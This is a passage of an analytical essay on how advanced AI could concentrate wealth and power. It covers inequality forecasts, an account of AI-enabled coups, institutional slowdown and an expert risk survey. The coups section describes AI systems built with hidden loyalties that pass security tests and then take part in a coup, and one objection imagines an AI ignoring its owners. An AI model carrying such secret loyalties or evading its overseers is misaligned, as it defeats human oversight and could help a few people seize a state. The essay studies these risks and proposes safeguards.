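If Trammell and Patel are right, income would become at least as unequal as wealth. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one person has everything). In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and more than 0.9 for shares in public companies. They use 0.95 to illustrate where income inequality might settle. The highest income figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Small differences in returns would then widen the gap. If one family's wealth grew by 12 percent a year and another's by 10 percent, the ratio of the first family's wealth to the second's would grow by a factor of about 2.5 in fifty years.

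The third premise bears most directly on elite turnover. Many great fortunes have come from new firms that took business from old ones. Investors needed the founders, so the founders could keep a large share of the company. Drago and Laine suggest that an investor might one day fund hundreds of start-ups run entirely by AI, without needing founders. Children's place in society would then depend on something a relative did before the change, such as working at OpenAI.

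Prices are one reason to doubt this picture. Trammell and Patel acknowledge that if some goods still required human work, those goods would become relatively expensive, and wages might make up a larger share of income. The technology writer Ben Thompson thinks people will go on creating work for one another. In *AI and the Human Condition*, he hopes that writers and other creators can earn a living from the communities that form around their work, though he admits this hope may be wishful thinking. Falling prices would also make people with tiny shares of the world's wealth much better off in absolute terms, but would not make it easier for them to move up the new hierarchy.

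Another objection is that the transition might ruin many of today's rich. Trammell and Patel themselves expect equipment to become obsolete faster, ordinary houses to lose their importance, and young companies built around AI to gain most. The richest newcomer on the 2026 *Forbes* list was a co-founder of OpenAI. So the transition could first replace much of the old elite and then protect the new one. As computing spread, turnover among leading firms followed a similar pattern.

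Thompson also finds it contradictory to imagine AI that can do everything in a world where today's property law still holds, according to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*. An AI that powerful might ignore its owners, or other people might refuse to respect the owners' claims. Either would prevent the outcome Trammell and Patel describe, though not necessarily in a way anyone would welcome.

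Governments could also tax the fortunes. Trammell and Patel think redistribution would become easier in one respect, as long as democracy lasted, because a state would no longer need to let people keep high incomes to encourage them to work. But capital can move abroad. Suppose an investor holds equal amounts in two countries and, after one raises its tax, puts all new investment in the other. At a 5 percent return, the low-tax country would hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one after about a decade. At a 100 percent return, this would take a year. Trammell and Patel therefore think a progressive tax on capital would need international agreement. Taxing land would avoid the problem, since nobody can move it, but natural resources earn only about 5 percent of global income.

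Drago and Laine are more pessimistic. They cite the historian Walter Scheidel's *The Great Leveler*, which concludes that large falls in inequality have come from total war, revolution, state collapse and plague rather than political choice. The British record partly fits this conclusion, since extending the vote did little to reduce the concentration of wealth before the First World War.

### Force: when a few people can seize a state

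Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled Coups*, argue that a very small group could use AI to take over a country, even an established democracy. Their argument can be set out in four premises:

1. Anyone who wants to seize a state needs many soldiers, officials and engineers to go along with it.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI could do these people's work.
3. A few people could make such AI obey only them.
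4. Nobody else would have comparable AI in time to stop them.

Davidson and his colleagues identify three risk factors for AI-enabled coups. Leaders of governments or armies could replace their staff with AI systems loyal to them personally, leaving no one to refuse an illegal order. The leaders of an AI company could build hidden loyalties into its systems, which might pass every security test, be adopted by an army and then take part in a coup. And a few senior people could have exclusive access to AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people or breaking into computers.

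They propose several safeguards, only some of which would change who had access:

| Safeguard | Who would act | Would it change who has access? |
|---|---|---|
| Enforced rules against using AI for a coup | AI developers | No |
| Audits for secret loyalties | AI developers | Only for the auditors |
| Sharing frontier systems with several independent parties | AI developers | Yes |
| Principles for how officials may use AI | Governments | No |
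| Closer oversight of frontier AI projects | Governments | Partly, if overseers can use the systems |
| Buying AI for critical uses from several suppliers | Governments | Yes |

Sharing has to be selective, because publishing a model that could plan a coup would give it to everyone who might attempt one. The people who most need access are those whose job is to check the powerful, such as legislators, courts and independent auditors. Vetted access, as practised in 2026, was designed to help companies defend their software and gave these people no special place. If the executive branch approves the list of users, as it reportedly began to do in the United States, vetting could even strengthen one of the groups that Davidson et al. worry about.

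Drago and Laine think it is unclear whether AI would, on balance, make coups easier. They point out that fewer people would need to cooperate if machines did the fighting, but that programmers could restrict the machines to lawful orders more firmly than any army can train soldiers to refuse unlawful ones. Much depends on who writes those restrictions and who can change them.

### Whether institutions would slow things down

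In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI will transform society, but argue that people and organizations will change more slowly than AI improves, which will limit how fast the transformation happens. They see existing institutions as an important source of stability that also needs serious reform. Kapoor and Narayanan argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that organizations in fields where mistakes are dangerous adopt AI decades after its invention.

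If that is right, workers would lose their leverage slowly enough for voters to respond, and fortunes would have time to change hands before owners of capital could do without workers. A coup by robot soldiers would also be unlikely any time soon, since armies test new weapons for years. Slow adoption is less reassuring about hacking, because an attacker can exploit flaws in a victim's software whether or not the victim uses AI. Organizations have been much slower to repair such flaws than AI has been to find them, so a small group with exclusive access to a model could attack before the repairs are made.

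A group that broke into a government's computers would still have to guard buildings, collect taxes and get officials to obey. If it relied on people for this, they could refuse, as they could with earlier plotters. So the argument about force depends partly on how far a country has already automated its army and administration. Kapoor and colleagues' view gives some reason to expect that automation to take a long time, but it is a weaker response to the case of a head of state who replaces officials a few at a time over many years.

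### How experts rate the risk

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. For each risk within their expertise, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the following five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

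The experts rated power centralization fourth for severity, with an average of 3.47 out of 5. The three risks above it, including weapons and cyberattacks, all scored 3.49, so the order of the top four means little. The experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm from power centralization by 2030 was 18 percent, with a confidence interval from 12 to 25 percent. The estimate fell to 11 percent if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions. One participant said that the companies building AI are "often best positioned to capture its benefits", which makes the problem hard to reverse by technical means. When asked for their three greatest concerns among the 24 risks, 23.5 percent of the experts included power centralization, second only to weapons and cyberattacks.

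The 18 percent covers more than the chance of a coup. The category also included unfair sharing of AI's benefits, and "catastrophic" could mean the loss of more than $100 billion, more than a million deaths, or a global collapse of democracy. Two experts could therefore give the same number while imagining very different events. The panel was also probably more worried than average. Only about a fifth of the 826 people with trackable invitations completed the survey, some other participants nominated themselves, and participants rated only risks they knew about. Earlier research found that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Saeri and colleagues also report that experts disagreed more about power centralization than about risks with a track record, such as cybercrime.

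### The tier behind each route

Each argument depends on a different kind of unequal access:

| Route | What matters most | What cheaper consumer plans would change |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | Employers' and governments' use of AI | Little |
| Wealth | Ownership of AI companies, chips and robots | Little, unless newcomers could build firms with them |
| Force | Internal models, and special versions for governments | Almost nothing |

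Workers could lose their leverage even if everyone had the same model. An employer who can run an agent for less than a salary can replace an employee whether or not that employee has a subscription too. Equal access might even speed up the change by making automation cheap for every firm. Drago and Laine want AI that makes people more useful instead of replacing them, and eventually AI that each person controls. Cheaper subscriptions wouldn't be enough to achieve this, because workers also need something to sell that employers can't get from their own agents.

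The wealth argument depends on who owns the AI systems rather than who uses them. Trammell and Patel note that private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent, and that ordinary savers can't easily invest in these firms. They suggest making it easier for small investors to pool their money, or encouraging fast-growing firms to sell shares to the public. Differences in the access consumers can afford matter mainly in the years before full automation, when a talented newcomer could still use cheap agents to build a company. Open-weight models help such newcomers, but they still need chips to run them.

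When it comes to the use of force, the gap that matters is between the strongest model that a few people control and the strongest one available to those who might stop them. The difference between a $20 plan and a $500 plan hardly matters, because neither gives anyone an army and the public models refuse many of the most dangerous requests. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has sped up makes the gap between the strongest models more worrying. A release rule such as Patel's would narrow it, as would evaluators who could see how a company's leaders used its internal models.

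Vetted access also matters to all three routes, though less dramatically, because it lets a gatekeeper decide which firms and countries can compete. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, calls this kind of power "private governance". He thinks it threatens people's rights most when a service is important, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and nobody can get them reviewed. Anthropic's programme for security firms meets some of these conditions. Anthropic's strongest models matter to the firms' business, and the programme offers no outside appeal, but Anthropic publishes its criteria and OpenAI sells an alternative. The White House's unpublished testing framework comes closer to meeting all four, since a company could not switch to another government.
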